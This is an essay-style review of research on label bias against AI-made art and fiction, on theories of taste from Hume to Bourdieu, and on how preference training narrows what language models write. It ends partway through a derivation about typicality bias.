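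The models in the MFA study date from 2024, but general readers still seem to like AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. It is harder to tell whether trained readers' views have changed, because there seem to be no blind ratings of 2026 models by professional writers. *Fabula* (2026) repeats writers' complaints about clichés, missing subtext and predictable endings, but it draws them from 2024 research and notes that newer models appear to write better.

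AI prose still has recognisable habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that, in a collection of texts from 34 models, leading models can tell AI writing from human writing and can often name the company behind it. But a recognisable style, such as Hemingway's, need not be bad. Professional writers might find the 2026 models as clichéd as GPT-4o, or they might already prefer them without fine-tuning.

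## Does AI art seem shallow only because people know a machine made it?

Knowing that a machine made a work does make it seem shallower. In experiments, people rate the same picture or story lower when it is labeled as AI-made, especially for depth and meaning. But some readers and artists also reject unlabeled AI work and can point to what is wrong with it.

The label explanation is most convincing when people change their opinion of a work that has stayed the same. In 2022, Jason Allen won the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets. He had made it with Midjourney, a program that turns text into images, and when people found out, there was an uproar on Twitter (Nautilus, *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art*, 2023). Anyone who admired the picture before the news and called it soulless afterwards was responding to how it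 was made.

Knowing that a machine made the work could explain why people enjoy AI art and also call it hollow. They often like it in blind tests, where they respond to the work itself. In public debate they respond to its source, and because they believe a machine has nothing to express, they conclude that the work is empty.

### The same paintings with different labels

A label experiment separates the effect of a work's stated source from the effect of its content. Researchers take one set of works and, for each participant, randomly label some as human-made and the rest as AI-made. Neither label goes with better works on average, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the labels.

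In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) used 30 AI-generated paintings from the website Artbreeder. In their first study, 149 people saw the paintings with about half labelled "human-created" and the rest "AI-created". They rated each from 1 to 5 for how much they liked it, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much money it would be worth. A second study, with 148 people, repeated these questions and added others about emotion, story, personal meaning, effort and time.

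| Rating | Advantage of the human label, first study (Cohen's d) | Advantage of the human label, second study (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Worth | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

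Profundity is the rating closest to what people mean by "shallow", and in the first study the label affected it almost three times as much as it affected liking. So a label can help create a gap between how much a person likes a painting and how deep she finds it. When she thinks an AI made it, she may enjoy it nearly as much but find much less depth in it.

In the second study, when the researchers compared paintings that people had rated equally for emotion, story, personal meaning, effort and time, the human label no longer gave any advantage in profundity. The AI-labelled paintings scored slightly higher, by 0.14 points. Perhaps people look for feelings and stories in a painting if they think a person made it, and find it more profound as a result. But each person gave all these ratings within moments of each other, so general goodwill towards "human" paintings could have raised them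 all.

Participants also saw both labels many times and had to confirm the label on every painting, which made the purpose of the study easy to guess. Because every painting had a label, the experiment cannot show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them.

### Label effects in galleries and in fiction

de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. The AI label had a small negative effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour and shape (six studies), and a small one on feelings such as liking and awe (27 studies). Its effect on judgements of meaning, which include profundity, creativity and skill, was moderate (26 studies). This matches the pattern in Bellaiche and colleagues' results, although their study may well be among those he combined.

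The size of the effect varied a good deal. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was stronger among older people, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. A gallery visitor sees the work at full size and may pay less attention to the label, while someone rating 30 small images on a screen has little else to judge by. Most of the evidence may therefore overstate how much labels matter to someone seeing a picture in person.

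De Rooij also objects that many experiments described the AI as an artist working alone. Allen says he tried 624 prompts before he got the picture he wanted, so "made by AI" leaves out much of the process. Still, the penalty does not depend entirely on describing the AI as working alone. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued art less even when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

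The largest body of evidence on writing is a set of 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In the Villanova experiment, ChatGPT's stories had a quality advantage of about the same size over human ones, so labeling such stories as AI-written might cancel their advantage.

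*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes attempts to remove the penalty readers give writing they believe is by an AI. The researchers varied the narrator and characters, gave the AI a name and a gender, and told readers about its abilities, but nothing worked reliably. Even prize-winning stories by human authors got lower ratings when readers believed that an AI had written them.

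In two of these experiments, the researchers asked people separately about a text's good and bad qualities, much as Togans and McConnell did with guilty pleasures. Readers who thought an AI had written the text thought less of it, but their feelings about it were no more mixed. In fiction, then, the label seems to lower readers' enjoyment along with their other judgments of the text, so it doesn't explain well why people go on enjoying work they call shallow.

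### A bus passenger in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later receives fashion advice from a friend. For *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles.

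Next, 556 people judged which of two versions better matched a given style. One group saw no author names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The correct labels turned a small preference for GPT-4 into roughly a tie. The difference between swapped and correct labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models. Queneau's fame may account for some of the effect on people, since the label named him. The effect remained when the researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but they did this only with the AI models.

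The models also had to explain their choices, and their reasons often reversed when the label changed. Their explanations described Wright's phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent as showing "deep commitment" under the correct label and as "caricatured" under an AI label. A critic who finds simple prose restrained in Hemingway and shallow in ChatGPT might be doing the same. However, Haverals and Martin did not ask people for reasons, so they have no direct evidence that human readers reverse theirs.

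One exercise suggests that labels have less influence when readers can check a mistake for themselves. GPT-4 was asked for a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, but its attempt used the forbidden "e" nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose it when it was credited to Queneau, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The groups are too small to show that the false label made people less likely to choose the text, but it evidently didn't hide the mistake.

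### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked his readers which ones a human had made. Twenty-four were by human artists, from Renaissance painters to digital illustrators, and 26 came from image generators. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that the two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both AI-made, as were the top two choices of the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art.

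These people may not be prejudiced, because Alexander chose the pictures to be difficult. He left out AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the familiar style of the image generator DALL-E. Read Max's *People prefer AI art because people* objects that this made the test unfair. Someone who is sick of typical AI pictures can like a hand-picked exception without contradicting herself.

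In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and judged who made it. These people thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while everyone else thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The researchers adjusted for the fact that some people call most pictures human and some pictures look human to most people. They found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite.

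The link was almost as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), and it appeared for all 50 pictures. So it can't be explained only by people recognising human masterpieces and loving them, because then it would appear only for human art.

People's opinions of AI art had surprisingly little influence on what they chose. Among those most hostile to it, 47% picked an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those most in favour and 52% expected by chance. The two groups differed more in who they thought had made their favourite. When it was AI-made, 80% of the hostile group thought a human had made it, compared with 56% of the enthusiasts. So more than a third of the hostile group (80% of 47%) had an AI-made favourite that they credited to a human.

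Chen and colleagues found a similar link in Porter and Machery's poetry data. In one part of that experiment, 230 people rated each poem and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. For each extra point out of 7 they gave a poem for quality, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it. This misled them because they rated the AI poems higher, at an average of 5.30 compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

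### Why favourites seem human

The label explanation predicts this link. If people enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, their own guesses in effect act as labels. In the poetry experiment, readers rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they guessed that a human had written it. The researchers told other participants about the author, and those participants rated poems 0.81 points higher under a poet's name than under an AI label. The link in the picture test was also strongest among people who disliked AI art, at 24.8 points, and weakest among enthusiasts, at 16.6 points.

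But a viewer's belief about who made a picture could be a result of her enjoyment rather than a cause of it. She may feel moved by the picture and conclude that a person must have made it. Some participants reasoned like this in their written comments, though words such as "soul", "beauty" and "meaning" appeared in only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures.

Both reactions could have another cause, such as a sense that every detail is there for a reason. Or people may want their answers to be consistent, and feel awkward about saying a machine made their favourite picture.

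The data cannot settle whether AI art seems shallow only because people know a machine made it. In the picture test, people named a favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so they could have chosen from those they already thought were human. In the poetry experiment the rating came first, but readers can suspect an AI before they finish the poem. Chamberlain and colleagues had earlier varied whether people rated the art before or after guessing who made it, and found that the order made no difference. A wish to give consistent answers would explain that result as well as the other causes do.

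To separate the causes, researchers would need to change people's enjoyment without changing the work. Chen and colleagues suggest a test like the experiment with strange background music, in which people stopped attributing their good feeling to a picture once they had another explanation for it. If viewers treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, pointing out another source of the pleasure should weaken the link between enjoying a work and believing a person made it. If the belief causes the pleasure, pointing out another source should make little difference.

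### Faults that people find without a label

Labels cannot explain two results from blind comparisons. Readers who defined kitsch as sentimental or easy usually picked the AI's story as the kitschier one, and trained readers preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models 73% of the time.

A defender of the label explanation could reply that people in a blind rating can still suspect that a machine made the work. This reply is serious because Chen and colleagues found that people form beliefs about who made an unlabelled work.

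But to explain the trained readers' choices, an unconfirmed suspicion would have to affect them about three times as much as an explicit label affected people in the Queneau experiment. Correct labels moved choices in that experiment 7.5 points away from the blind result, while the trained readers' choices were 23 points away from an even split. The comparison is only rough because the two tasks were different, and professional writers may feel strongly enough about AI for suspicion to have that large an effect. A better test would ask trained readers to guess the author after each comparison and check whether they still reject the AI excerpts they think are human.

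Some faults are visible whatever the viewer suspects. Before the Turing test went public, Alexander tried it on a friend who makes digital art under the name Ilzo. He especially liked *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway, but she thought it was particularly bad. She pointed out that the ornaments don't look like worn-down versions of anything, that discs that should match differ in size and colour, and that only one of the two columns has a doorway. She may have looked for these mistakes because she suspected an AI made the picture, but they would be there even if she hadn't suspected it.

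Some evidence also suggests that the features people like in AI art are the ones that make it recognisable as AI. Van Hees et al. (2023), in *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of human and AI artworks to two groups. The AI works that one group tended to prefer were easier for the other group to identify as AI (a correlation of 0.42 across 50 pairs), so those works must have had something recognisable in them apart from any label.

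The common complaints about AI art also differ in how much they depend on knowing who made it. "Soulless" is partly a claim about the maker, so people may well say it more readily once they know the maker is a machine. "Generic" is a claim about how a work compares with other works. "Eyes that shine like stars above" is a stock image whether ChatGPT or a student wrote it. Knowing that a machine made the work therefore explains "soulless" much better than it explains "generic".

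### Whether a work's origin should count

Knowing who or what made a work can reasonably affect how people judge it, although researchers usually call the label effect a bias. People care about origins in human art too. In an experiment by Newman and Bloom, which Bellaiche and colleagues cite, people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. An artwork's originality depends on what came before it, so an exact copy can be as beautiful as the original but much less of an achievement.

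Effort is a weaker reason. People often treat it as a sign of quality, which makes sense if they can't judge the work directly. Once they have looked closely, the hours spent should matter less. Effort can still be part of what they admire, as with a portrait painted by hand on a grain of rice, which a machine could print without any comparable feat. But most poems are not feats of that kind, and learning that a bad poem took a year to write doesn't make it any better.

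There is a better case for considering intention, because it affects what a viewer can reasonably look for. Someone who wonders why Magritte covered the lovers' faces assumes that he had a reason. If nobody chose to put a doorway in only one column of *Ancient Gate*, the question of why it is there may have no answer. Roland Barthes and other literary theorists have argued that the author should be irrelevant to what a text means, and a viewer can find a meaning that no one intended. AI pictures also involve some intention, since Allen rejected hundreds of results before he accepted one.

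Sincerity matters for some kinds of work and hardly at all for others. A reader moved by a memoir of grief has been misled if nobody died, but Kelly Railton did not need to lose a daughter to write about Tom on his park bench. Learning that no one's heart was broken gives readers a reason to think less of the Byron imitation if they value it as a confession, but not if they value it for its rhythm.

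These reasons concern meaning more than pleasure. Similarly, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, reports that details about an artist's life or intentions increase non-experts' interest and understanding more than their pleasure. People could therefore be using relevant information sensibly when AI labels affect their judgments of profundity more than their liking.

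It could equally come from prejudice, and some results fit that explanation better. De Rooij found that labels slightly affected how people judged features such as colour, which don't depend on who made the picture, though this finding rests on only six studies. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people found the same works less creative and less awe-inspiring when they were labelled as AI-made. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are* (2023), in one of these experiments only people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human showed the bias.

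All the paintings in Bellaiche and colleagues' study were made by AI, so the "human-created" labels were false. If a painter's intentions rightly count towards profundity, people overrated the paintings with those labels, and the lower ratings they gave under the AI label were better informed. If only the image should count, either label could have misled them.

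## Which deserves more trust, the liking or the judgement of shallowness?

A reader's liking is better evidence of whether a work will please her and people like her, but a careful critic's judgement that it is shallow tells us more about whether it will reward rereading. That judgement needs more support, though, because a critic who calls a poem shallow may only be expressing a preference.

### Hume's wine tasters

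The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up this problem in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He starts from the view that every feeling is right because it refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can respond differently to the same object without any of them being wrong. But he points out that hardly anyone sticks to this view. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, as Milton's equal, most readers would find it as absurd as calling a molehill a mountain.

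*The Concept of the Aesthetic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes eighteenth-century theorists who hoped to settle questions of artistic quality by reasoning from principles, as Descartes had done in physics. Hume thought the rules of art were only generalisations about what had pleased people in many countries and ages. So for him quality still rests on pleasure, and the question is whose pleasure counts and under what conditions.

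Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. He calls this ability to notice small ingredients "delicacy".

The key shows that the two men detected something real, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, an editor can show a reader that "eyes that shine like stars above" is a stock image, but she still has to explain why that is a fault. Hume's advice is to find a case where the reader already accepts the principle. If he dislikes a comparison of teeth to pearls in another poem, she can ask why he accepts the stars. She can't make this argument if he enjoys both comparisons.

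A good critic also needs good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Practice includes returning to the same work, because readers in the rush of a first reading miss how its parts fit together. Hume describes a "florid and superficial" kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon grows dull, which is close to what critics say about AI prose. Comparison matters because even a crude painting has some attractive colour, and someone who has seen nothing better will admire it.

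By Hume's standards, many of the readers who preferred AI stories judged them in poor conditions. Few participants in the kitsch experiment can have read a story twice, and those in the Villanova experiment read only one story each. But Hume also tells critics to set aside any friendship or enmity with the author, which disqualifies many critics too. Someone who despises AI and knows that ChatGPT wrote a poem is a bad judge of it. The trained readers who compared excerpts blind came closer to meeting Hume's conditions than either group.

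Hume also allows readers to correct the critics. He thought the Italian poet Ariosto pleased people despite his improbable plots. But he says that if people turned out to enjoy the plots themselves, the plots would not be faults, and the critics' rule against them would be wrong. ChatGPT's stories tend to state their themes outright, which creative writing teachers mark down. If well-read people still enjoyed this when they reread the stories, the teachers would have a reason to stop.

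One weakness of liking is that people easily attribute their feelings to the wrong cause, a point of Hume's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* discusses. The experiment with strange background music showed the same thing. A good critic therefore works out which features of a work produced her feeling before she judges it.

### The test of time

Hume's main example is Homer, who pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Hume did not believe such a reputation could survive changes of religion, government and language.

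Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* defends a limited version of this test. If critics in very different periods agree that a work is excellent, we can often know that it is. If a work fails the test, we learn little, since it may have disappeared, or critics may have dismissed it because of the artist's sex, race or class.

ChatGPT's poems are only a few years old, so not having passed the test of time doesn't count against them. But Chaucer and Byron, two of the human poets in Porter and Machery's experiment, have kept their reputations for centuries, which is a reason to suspect that people who preferred the imitations missed something in the originals. It isn't a strong reason, because a great poet's reputation doesn't show that every poem is good. It also doesn't apply to the prize-winning stories in the kitsch experiment, which are as untested as GPT-4o's.

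### Why an ordinary reader should care about critics

A reader who enjoys ChatGPT's stories could accept everything Hume says about good critics without being one or wanting to become one. In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why such a person should care what ideal critics enjoy. According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), he answered that these critics can lead her to greater pleasure.

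The argument starts from masterpieces, which have pleased many kinds of people over long periods. Critics who fully appreciate masterpieces have shown that they can recognise what makes art rewarding. When they praise a less famous work, the commuter therefore has some reason to think she could enjoy it too, perhaps more than what she reads now.

Jeffrey Wieand doubted that people can change their taste much. In his view, the commuter can learn from the critics' verdicts only whether her taste is good or bad. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* sides with Levinson but treats a critic's verdict as a forecast that becomes less reliable the more people differ in what they can enjoy. General readers in the MFA study agreed only slightly more often than chance about which excerpts were better, so forecasts for any one of them may often be wrong. And if the commuter would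 need two years of study to enjoy an avant-garde novel, she might reasonably spend the time on something else.

A further problem, according to Kieran's *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* (2008), is that a person is unlikely to know how an ideally trained version of herself would respond to art, because her character and life history affect her responses. The commuter can't tell whether more reading would spoil ChatGPT's stories for her.

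She might also lose something by improving her taste. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to perfect his taste, and Oliver hesitates. Levinson had worried that people with perfect taste would all like the same things, and suggested in reply that they could still choose differently among equally good works. In *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2013) finds this and Levinson's other replies unconvincing.

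But Riggle thinks Oliver really fears losing his attachment to the works he loves, rather than sameness, since people are usually delighted to meet someone who loves the same music. Riggle gives the example of the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home so much that he did not envy the Italians their skies.

This is a good reason for Oliver to turn down the critic's offer, but it doesn't make the critic wrong about Mozart. Similarly, a couple who danced to an AI-made song at their wedding can keep loving it while agreeing that it is generic.

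### Kant and the demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant distinguished preferences from judgements of taste differently. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he says that a man who calls wine from the Canary Islands agreeable should be willing to add "to me". Someone who calls a thing beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, although her judgement rests on her own pleasure. Kant thought she could make this claim only if her pleasure did not depend on any personal interest in the object.

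Kant's distinction doesn't separate critics from general readers. A critic may merely find ChatGPT's poems disagreeable, while a participant who rates one as beautiful may think everyone should see its beauty. If two people each demand the other's agreement, the distinction explains what they are arguing about but doesn't show who is right.

Kant also held that people must judge for themselves, and that even praise from a hundred people is not a proper basis for calling a work beautiful. Robson argues that no one can accept both this rule and the test of time, because that test relies on what other people have said. He keeps the test and rejects Kant's rule. If Robson is right, a person who has never read an AI novel can reasonably believe reliable critics who call it shallow, whereas on Kant's view she has to read it first.

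### Contempt for easy pleasure

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that educated people mark their rank by refusing pleasures that are open to everyone. The book draws on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. Working-class respondents were especially fond of *The Blue Danube*, for example, while university teachers favoured Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Ortlieb and Carbon quote Bourdieu's description of this attitude, in which work seems "shallow" and "cheap" because it is easy to understand.

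AI writing is an obvious target for such contempt. It costs almost nothing, anyone can produce it, and it is easy to read, so admiring it won't impress literary people.

The social origin of a taste doesn't show that the judgements based on it are false. A banker may study wine only to impress his clients and still correctly detect a note of leather in it. Bourdieu's account gives a stronger reason to distrust critics if they would condemn easy work however good it was. Their verdicts would then be no evidence of its quality, just as a stuck thermometer is no evidence of the temperature, even when its reading happens to be right.

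One way to test the judgement of shallowness is to see whether critics' verdicts change when a work's quality changes but its social associations do not. In the MFA study, trained readers rejected most excerpts from prompted models but preferred those from fine-tuned ones, including a crude scene full of internet slang, so they were evidently not rejecting vulgarity or machine writing as such. However, the fine-tuned models were imitating authors whom writing programmes tend to admire, so prestige may have increased along with quality. A better test would be whether trained readers can tell skilful from clumsy writing in warm, easy popular fiction.

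General readers' quality ratings are also a poor guide to merit if they rate any smooth poem highly. A social or psychological explanation can therefore make both groups' quality judgements less trustworthy, but not their reports of enjoyment, which are not claims about merit.

Zahrádka (2014), in *Does "Great" Art Exist?*, regards the sociological objection to the artistic canon as the most important one, because it questions whether any aesthetic judgement can hold for everyone. But such judgements are hard to give up. Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics* points out that literary scholars who reject them in public still have to decide which books are worth teaching.

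### The case against kitsch

Some critics think that enjoying kitsch is bad for people. In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), the American critic Clement Greenberg imagined a Russian peasant looking at a Picasso and at a battle scene that Greenberg wrongly attributed to Ilya Repin. The peasant would have to reflect on the Picasso before he got much from it, whereas he could enjoy the battle scene without that effort. Greenberg also warned that totalitarian governments use kitsch to win over their subjects.

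The Point's *AI Art and Kitsch* applies his argument to an AI image, posted by the White House, of Donald Trump standing in the Colosseum among tattered American flags. Its only purpose is to illustrate its caption, a quotation about "the man in the arena". Nobody would have paid an artist to paint this for a social media post, but AI makes such pictures almost free.

The danger here comes from how people use the picture. Easy art can be harmless, as with a city mural of a tropical sunset and the words "You are welcome", in which the same article finds similar aesthetic faults. Serving a message doesn't make a picture bad either, since most medieval altarpieces served one and aren't kitsch.

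Kulka's third condition rests on his complaint that kitsch gets its appeal from its subject. When a reader cries over GPT-4o's story about the toy lion, she is mostly responding to the idea of a dead child. This is a reason to give the story less credit, but it doesn't make her response worthless. People also cry over blurred photographs of dead friends, and we don't think they are mistaken.

The British philosopher Roger Scruton went further and said that kitsch makes people think they feel something deep when they feel nothing, which is hard to believe of someone in tears. The novelist Milan Kundera, whom Klinge and colleagues quote, has a more plausible account, in which kitsch produces two tears. The first is for children running on the grass. The second is for how nice it is to be moved by them along with everyone else, and Kundera thinks this second tear makes it kitsch.

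*On AI Kitsch* (Davis, 2026) cites a similar view from the philosopher Denis Dutton, who considered the response to kitsch largely self-congratulatory. Davis argues that people who praise bad AI art also learn to approve of the technology and the companies behind it. But people can also congratulate themselves on admiring Picasso, and they can love an AI picture while distrusting the company whose software produced it.

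Robert Solomon defended sentimental responses to art in *On Kitsch and Sentimentality* (1991). He understood sentimentality as an appeal to tender feelings such as pity and affection, and suspected that its critics were uncomfortable with those feelings. He answered the charge that sentimental art distorts its subject by arguing that all emotions are selective. For example, a woman's love for her partner is still real even though she dwells on his or her good qualities.

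Some kinds of selection do matter, however. The philosopher Mark Jefferson argued in 1983 that sentimentality misrepresents people and things, especially by making them seem more innocent than they are. A reader might say that GPT-4o lets the father off too lightly when it ends his story with a flicker of resolve. Another reader could answer that the story spends most of its length on his guilt. They can check this disagreement against the text, which they could not do if the first reader had only called the story sentimental. Solomon's defence shows that there need be nothing wrong with a person who enjoys a tender story, but it does not show that the story is good.

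### No artistic intention

Klinge and colleagues also argue that AI output lacks artistic value because the model doesn't mean anything by it. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. A work has artistic value only if someone intended to communicate something through it.
2. A language model has no such intention, because it generates likely next words and has no inner life.
3. Nobody else supplies the intention.

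How a model generates words does not prove the second premise, just as a description of Byron's brain cells would not prove that he meant nothing. The claim that models have no inner life is more relevant, but Klinge and colleagues assert it with little argument. They add that giving a model an internal monologue would not help, because a language model would write that too, making it kitsch, but this assumes what they are trying to prove.

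Even if they are right about models, a user can still have an artistic intention. In *Does a Mechanistic Etiology Reduce Artistic Agency?*, Anscomb (2017) argues that a mechanical process, such as photography, does not necessarily reduce an artist's agency, which she defines as the realisation of artistic intentions. Jason Allen, who tried hundreds of prompts for his prize-winning picture, can make a similar case. Klinge and colleagues accept that people with original aims can use models well, and object only to work made with no human in the process.

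How much of an AI-generated work the user intended varies widely. Porter and Machery asked for poems in a poet's style and kept the first results, so no person chose the images of a broken heart or eyes like stars.

The premise that artistic value requires intention is also doubtful. If part of a work's artistic value is that it changes how readers see its subject, a line that nobody meant could have that value, though readers could not admire it as someone's insight. Whether AI work can have artistic value therefore depends partly on whether the term means what a work does for its audience or what its maker accomplished. *Bizarre Love Triangle* (Grba, 2026) includes both, and describes art as an interaction between artists, audiences and their social and technical circumstances.

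Intention isn't enough to prevent kitsch. Thomas Kinkade meant his glowing cottages to comfort people, but critics call them kitsch. In Grba's opinion, some professional artists with serious aims have made it too. One example is the science fiction film *Report 5923* (2023), for which the duo y7 trained a language model on a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin and on their favourite works of theory. They filled their image prompts with technical terms to avoid the image generator's usual style, and made the main character an old woman to avoid its stereotypes of women. Grba still found malformed hands and a pretentious story.

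For *Le travail des rêves* (2024), Aurèce Vettier used AI to turn descriptions of dreams into images, then made oil paintings from the images. The paintings reminded Grba of *The People's Choice* (1994–1997), in which Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid polled the public about art and painted the results as a satire on average taste. Vettier's work was similar but not intended as satire.

Grba thinks more highly of a 2023 installation by Jake Elwes. In it, one AI system illustrates sentences from Susan Sontag's essay *Against Interpretation*, and another describes the resulting pictures. As the meaning drifts, viewers can see how unreliable these systems are. Elwes and y7 both had intentions and used AI, so neither intention nor the use of AI can explain why Grba thinks Elwes's work succeeded and y7's failed.

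These verdicts come from one critic, who chose most of his examples to illustrate faults. Many of the works he discusses were finalists or winners at prestigious festivals and competitions. Grba suggests that such works are well regarded in the art world partly because attractive but slight art suits a market driven by profit. He may be right, but the juries presumably had expertise too, so expert judgement won't settle the matter.

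Gyburg Uhlmann's *The Even Sheen of AI* (2025), as Klinge and colleagues summarise it, argues that language models produce homogeneous writing, which repeats familiar patterns and arouses emotion without requiring thought. Readers can check this by comparing many outputs, whether or not they believe a model can have intentions. But sameness is mainly a fault in a collection. A reader's first story about a grieving father is just as moving if the model has written a thousand like it, though it is less original.

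### When each response is good evidence

A person's enjoyment is excellent evidence that a work pleased her on that occasion. If she keeps returning to it, that is also evidence that she will go on enjoying it. If many people with different tastes like it too, other readers have reason to expect to like it. None of this shows that the work is original, because people can love a story without knowing how many others it resembles.

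A judgement of shallowness deserves the most trust when the critic knows comparable works, has read this one more than once, and judged it without knowing whether a person or an AI made it. It also helps if she can point to faults that others can check and has praised easy work before. Her verdict is then good evidence that the work has little artistic value and some evidence that people will tire of it, but it is not evidence that they didn't enjoy it.

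General readers' quality ratings are good evidence that a work is clear and effective on a first reading, but weaker evidence of anything that takes rereading or wide knowledge to notice. General readers' ratings are probably a better guide than a critic's for choosing a wedding poem, which the guests will hear once. An editor choosing poems for an anthology that people will keep for years has more reason to listen to the critic.

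Some disagreements will remain even between good judges. Hume thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could show which preference was right.

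## How does training on preferences change what models write?

Training on preferences makes a model's writing more pleasant and less varied. It can turn a slight majority preference into something the model writes nearly every time, and if raters lean towards familiar text, it magnifies that tendency too. But the sameness of AI writing has other causes, and an earlier stage of training often removes more variety than preference training does.

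### From a choice to a score

Suppose 100 raters compare two endings for a story about estranged brothers. In ending A the brothers embrace, and in ending B one of them drives past the other's house without stopping. Sixty raters choose A.

Developers usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each text has a reward, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends on the two rewards:

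P(A over B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a 60% chance corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41. The reward model learns to assign rewards that fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The score doesn't show the kind of disagreement that Hume thought no standard could settle. A score difference of 0.41 could mean that all the raters found the endings nearly equal and wavered between them, or that 60 people firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B.

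### From a score to a new model

Next, the developers adjust the writing model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

KL divergence measures this distance. It is large when the new model often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. Reward models make mistakes, and without the penalty the writing model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the same goal but trains the writing model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

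The ideal solution has a simple form, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the new model writes A 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, the difference in reward counts ten times as much. The odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time and rarely writes the ending that 40 raters preferred, in which the brother drives past.

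*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a model trained on their preferences can produce the majority's choice at a rate far higher than the share of people who prefer it. The paper attributes this loss of variety to the KL penalty, whose weight, β, controls both how varied the outputs are and how close they stay to the starting model's.

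Raters also judge one pair at a time. Someone who picks a story about a lighthouse keeper can't tell that the model has written many more like it, so the preference data don't record any objection to the repetition.

### How a taste for familiar text grows

In the example so far, raters could have had any reason for choosing A. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that one common reason is typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text over equally good text that is unusual. They base this partly on the research on fluency. To measure how typical a text is, they use its probability under a base model, meaning a model that has only learned to predict the next token. They then split the reward into two parts, leaving aside a noise term that cancels out:

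reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The number α is the strength of the bias, and zero means no bias. Putting this reward into the solution above gives:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(true quality ÷ β) × exp[(α ÷ β) × log(starting probability)]

The last factor is just the starting probability raised to the power α ÷ β, so the expression simplifies:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

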